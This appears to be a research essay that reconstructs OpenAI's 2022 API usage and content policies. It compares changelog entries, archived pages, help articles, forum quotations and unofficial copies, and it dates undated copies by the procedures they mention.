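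OpenAI was not especially vague by industry standards. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* counted 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 policies, of which OpenAI's contained 46. The average for developers that kept their models closed was 20, and only Anthropic, with 69, had more than OpenAI and Cohere. However, a longer list does not define the limits of each restriction. Broad wording is also useful because it can cover harms that nobody listed. OpenAI admitted in March 2022 that it had been slower to deal with some misuse where it "did not have clear policies on the subject".

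The complaint about enforcement is harder to answer. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) notes that banning users requires detailed monitoring, and that it is unclear how much monitoring takes place. OpenAI has described its methods in general terms, and in March 2022 it said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Without such figures, outsiders mostly learn of individual cases when somebody complains, as Rohrer did by posting OpenAI's email.

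Stricter enforcement would mean closer surveillance of what people write, and it could lead companies to ban researchers who test models for weaknesses. OpenAI said in a 2021 post that it worked with researchers studying the prohibited harms, but its 2026 policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing".

OpenAI has answered criticism of the rules by saying that they might change as it learns more about "use and abuse of our models", as the February 2023 text put it. The 2026 version includes a similar statement. This is a reasonable defence of imperfect wording, and the political rule did become clearer. It is less helpful to a developer whose chatbot becomes unacceptable halfway through the work, and it does not address whether OpenAI applies the rules consistently. The 2026 policies let users appeal decisions they think are mistaken, which may help those users but does not give outsiders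 any figures on enforcement.

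## Which copies survive and what they prove

No complete, readable copy of the policy page from 2022 has been found. The surviving evidence is OpenAI's changelog, old links, a form, some forum quotations, and fuller texts from before and after that year. Much of it is undated, so researchers have to date a passage before using it as evidence of the 2022 rules.

### The page's addresses

OpenAI moved the rules at least three times. Archived copies may exist at each of the four addresses, but only two have a firm date.

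| Address | Earliest evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| /docs/use-case-guidelines | Book from August 2021 | Known |
| /docs/usage-guidelines/content-policy | Help article from about late August 2022 | Inferred |
| /docs/usage-policies | Unofficial copy of the February 2023 text | Inferred |
| /policies/usage-policies | Print made on 3 October 2025 | Known, but the move may have been much earlier |

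The first two addresses were on beta.openai.com, OpenAI's documentation site, and the last is on its main website. Packt printed the first address in its 2021 book, and the second contains the name OpenAI gave the document in November 2021.

That second address comes from OpenAI's *How can I deactivate the content filter in the Playground?* The Playground is a web page where people can try the models without writing code. OpenAI explained there how to turn off warnings about sensitive text, and linked to the content policy, which it said still applied. The link suggests that the content policy had its own page under the usage guidelines, but it may have been a section of a longer page, because some documentation sites give each section a separate address.

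The Playground article is undated, but OpenAI probably created it in late August 2022. A collection of OpenAI help articles survives on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and the article numbers appear to rise in order of creation. The Playground article, number 6503842, falls between two articles that contain dates. Number 6485334 lists models "as of August 2022" and announces price cuts for 1 September, while number 6516417 has screenshots whose file names contain the date 30 August 2022. The images in the Playground article have serial numbers just below those of the screenshots, and at the rate these numbers rose over the next year, the gap is about four days.

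However, an article's number doesn't show when its current wording was written. The collection's article on deleting an account, for example, has a number from mid-2022 but screenshots from January 2024. OpenAI could therefore have added the content policy link after August, though probably not long after, because the link leads to the beta site and many of the collection's articles already use a newer address, platform.openai.com. The screenshots also mean that the collection was copied almost a year or more after the merger, and that the old link was still in place then.

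The third address is less certain. It comes from the path of an unofficial copy of the February 2023 text, and OpenAI may have adopted it before or after the merger. If OpenAI was already using it in late 2022, anyone who later followed a link from that year would have found the merged text there. This may be one reason why people date the merger to 2022, though there is no direct evidence that it is. OpenAI was certainly using the name soon after the merger, since its terms of use of 14 March refer to "our Usage Policies" (OpenAI, 2023). A database of software licences preserves those terms.

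### What web archives hold

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated captures of web pages, is the most obvious place to look for the missing text. No capture of /docs/usage-policies or its subpages has been found, though the archive may hold one. The older addresses are also worth checking, since OpenAI may have used the third address for only part of 2022, or not at all that year.

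A capture might also be unreadable. Some websites first send the browser an almost empty page, then use a script to fetch the text. If the archive saved only that first page, its calendar would still show a capture for that day, but the capture would open blank, so somebody has to open it to check that it contains the rules.

One readable capture from the period helps, although it is of a different page. A mirror site reproduces the blog index of OpenAI (2022) as the Wayback Machine stored it on 25 November 2022. The index dates OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* to 10 August. In that post OpenAI introduced the Moderation endpoint, a free tool that checks text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. OpenAI said that "our content policy" prohibited all four. This is the best dated evidence that OpenAI used that name in 2022 and that the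 policy still covered those subjects, but the post does not reproduce the policy's wording.

The capture confirms the post's title and date, but the wording comes from OpenAI's current website. OpenAI does alter old posts, at least cosmetically. Its November 2021 post now has an illustration made with DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. The text of that post can be checked against AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021), which quoted parts of it on the day it appeared. The quotations include OpenAI's plan to keep "refining our Usage Guidelines", and the article also mentions the Content Guidelines, so both names in the post are original.

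Open Terms Archive, a project that records successive versions of companies' terms, started following AI services too late to capture the 2022 page. One collection, described in *GenAI Contrib*, checked 48 services twice a day from 26 September 2023 to 1 December 2025. Another, described in *GenAI EU*, began in November 2025. The project's earliest record of OpenAI's policies found so far is Bai's memo describing the revision of 10 January 2024.

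The 2022 page might survive in Open Terms Archive's *contrib collection dataset* (2026), a general collection of documents from 382 service providers going back to October 2012. Each version is a separate text file with the date and time in its name, so a 2022 version would be easy to recognise and probably readable. It is unclear whether the collection includes OpenAI's usage rules.

OpenAI publishes some of its own old documents. Its *Business terms* (2023) is an archived page of the August 2023 terms, and its current usage policies link to a previous version. In the October 2025 print, that version's address ends in "revisions/1", which suggests that OpenAI had only just begun to publish old versions of the usage policies. If so, the series would not go back to 2022.

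### Copies made by programmers

Developers who use the API often copy OpenAI's documentation into their own projects. RageAgainstThePixel's *Namespace OpenAI.Moderations*, part of the documentation for a code library, describes the Moderation endpoint as a way to check whether text complies with "OpenAI's content policy". An unofficial copy of OpenAI's API documentation describes the same check but uses the term "usage policies". OpenAI probably changed the wording around the time of the merger, and the library's documentation still has the old version. Neither page contains any of the 2022 rules.

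The same unofficial copy includes the February 2023 policies, with their date and changelog. It is the only nearly complete text from close to 2022, but it has lost its formatting and may have lost some content. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* quotes a version that lists examples under broad prohibitions, such as disinformation under fraudulent or deceptive activity. The unofficial copy has the prohibitions but none of the examples.

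The person who made the copy may have missed the examples, which would have been easy if readers had to click on an item to see them. Or OpenAI may have added the examples later, which would mean it didn't record the change, because the changelog has no entry between February 2023 and January 2024. Engadget's report of a ban on political campaigning in March 2023 makes an unrecorded revision somewhat more likely. If OpenAI left revisions out of the changelog in 2023, it may have done so in 2022 too, so copies made between the same two changelog entries could differ.

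### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the evidence by how much it can establish about the page in 2022, starting with the most useful.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's changelog | When OpenAI made its main revisions | No wording from the rules |
| App Registration form | The launch arrangement and the name "use case policy" | Date inferred; refers to the policy without quoting it |
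| Moderation post, August 2022 | The name "content policy" and four prohibited subjects | No definitions |
| Playground help article | The content policy's address | Date inferred |
| OpenAI's post of November 2021 | Nine categories of prohibited content | Six weeks too early |
| Forum quotations | Single rules about applications | Mostly undated and without context |
| Unofficial copy, February 2023 | The list that replaced both policies | Too late and possibly incomplete |

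The order would be different for other questions. For how OpenAI defined harassment, the November 2021 post comes first, though it can't show that the definition was unchanged a year later. A rule that appears in both that post and the February 2023 text, such as the ban on generating malware, was probably in force throughout 2022. Its wording may have changed in between, and the February 2023 version is only the phrase "Generation of malware".

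Forum quotations can preserve exact wording that survives nowhere else. A reply in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* quotes the ban on applications whose users are "misled to believe that generative responses are coming from a human". The reply attributes this line to the "use-case guidelines", a title OpenAI was still using in March 2022, so the quotation could come from either year.

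OpenAI has not dated its changelog entries consistently. The print made on 3 October 2025 already has an entry dated 29 October, the day the new policies would take effect. A year later, OpenAI dated an entry 21 October 2026 for changes effective on 20 November. The 2022 entries mention no separate effective dates, so each most likely gives the day of the change. *New Open AI App Review Process* quotes the October 2022 entry but cannot confirm the day, because the surviving text of the thread is undated.

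### Dating the registration form

An undated copy can often be dated from the terms and procedures it mentions, if OpenAI introduced or dropped them on known dates. The copy was probably made between the latest introduction and the first removal after that. OpenAI's registration form has three features that can be used this way.

| Feature of the form | Matching change | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
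| Developers can launch without waiting for a reply | OpenAI stopped making them wait on 25 October 2022 | Not before 25 October |
| Developers have to register | OpenAI ended registration on 9 November 2022 | Not after 9 November |
| Products must comply with the "use case policy" | OpenAI merged the policies on 15 February 2023 | Not after 15 February |

The form therefore dates from between 25 October and 9 November 2022. Its wording supports the first date, because it allows developers to launch "as long as your application complies with our policies", which is almost the same condition as in the changelog entry for 25 October.

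The earlier limit is stronger because OpenAI could hardly have told developers that they didn't need to wait while it was still making them wait, although it may have drafted the form a few days early. Old wording can stay online for years, and the form itself was still available long after OpenAI had stopped requiring it. The later limit still holds because it depends on a procedure as well as a name, and OpenAI had no reason to write a registration form once registration had ended.

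The result applies to the form as a whole, but individual sentences may be older. OpenAI wrote that developers could launch "after submitting review", which is an odd phrase for a registration form and may be left over from App Review. The form is good evidence of how launching worked in those two weeks, but weaker evidence of when OpenAI first wrote any particular sentence.

### A second example and a false match

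The same method gives a narrower date for the Sharing & Publication Policy, which survives on a site where volunteers collect and annotate terms of service. Its App Review requirement dates this copy to between March and October 2022. The copy also refers readers to OpenAI's "free content filter", which a later version changed to "free Moderation endpoint", the tool OpenAI introduced on 10 August. The copy therefore probably dates from August at the latest, though OpenAI may have taken months to update the reference.

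Anyone dating a copy also needs to check which policy it reproduces. In 2022 OpenAI had another "Content Policy", for DALL·E 2, and the help article that reproduces it could easily be mistaken for the missing API policy. Eight of its eleven categories have close counterparts among the API policy's nine, and both policies define spam in the same words. But the DALL·E policy is about images, which it requires to be "G-rated", meaning suitable for all ages. It also has categories for shocking content, illegal activity and health, but none for malware.
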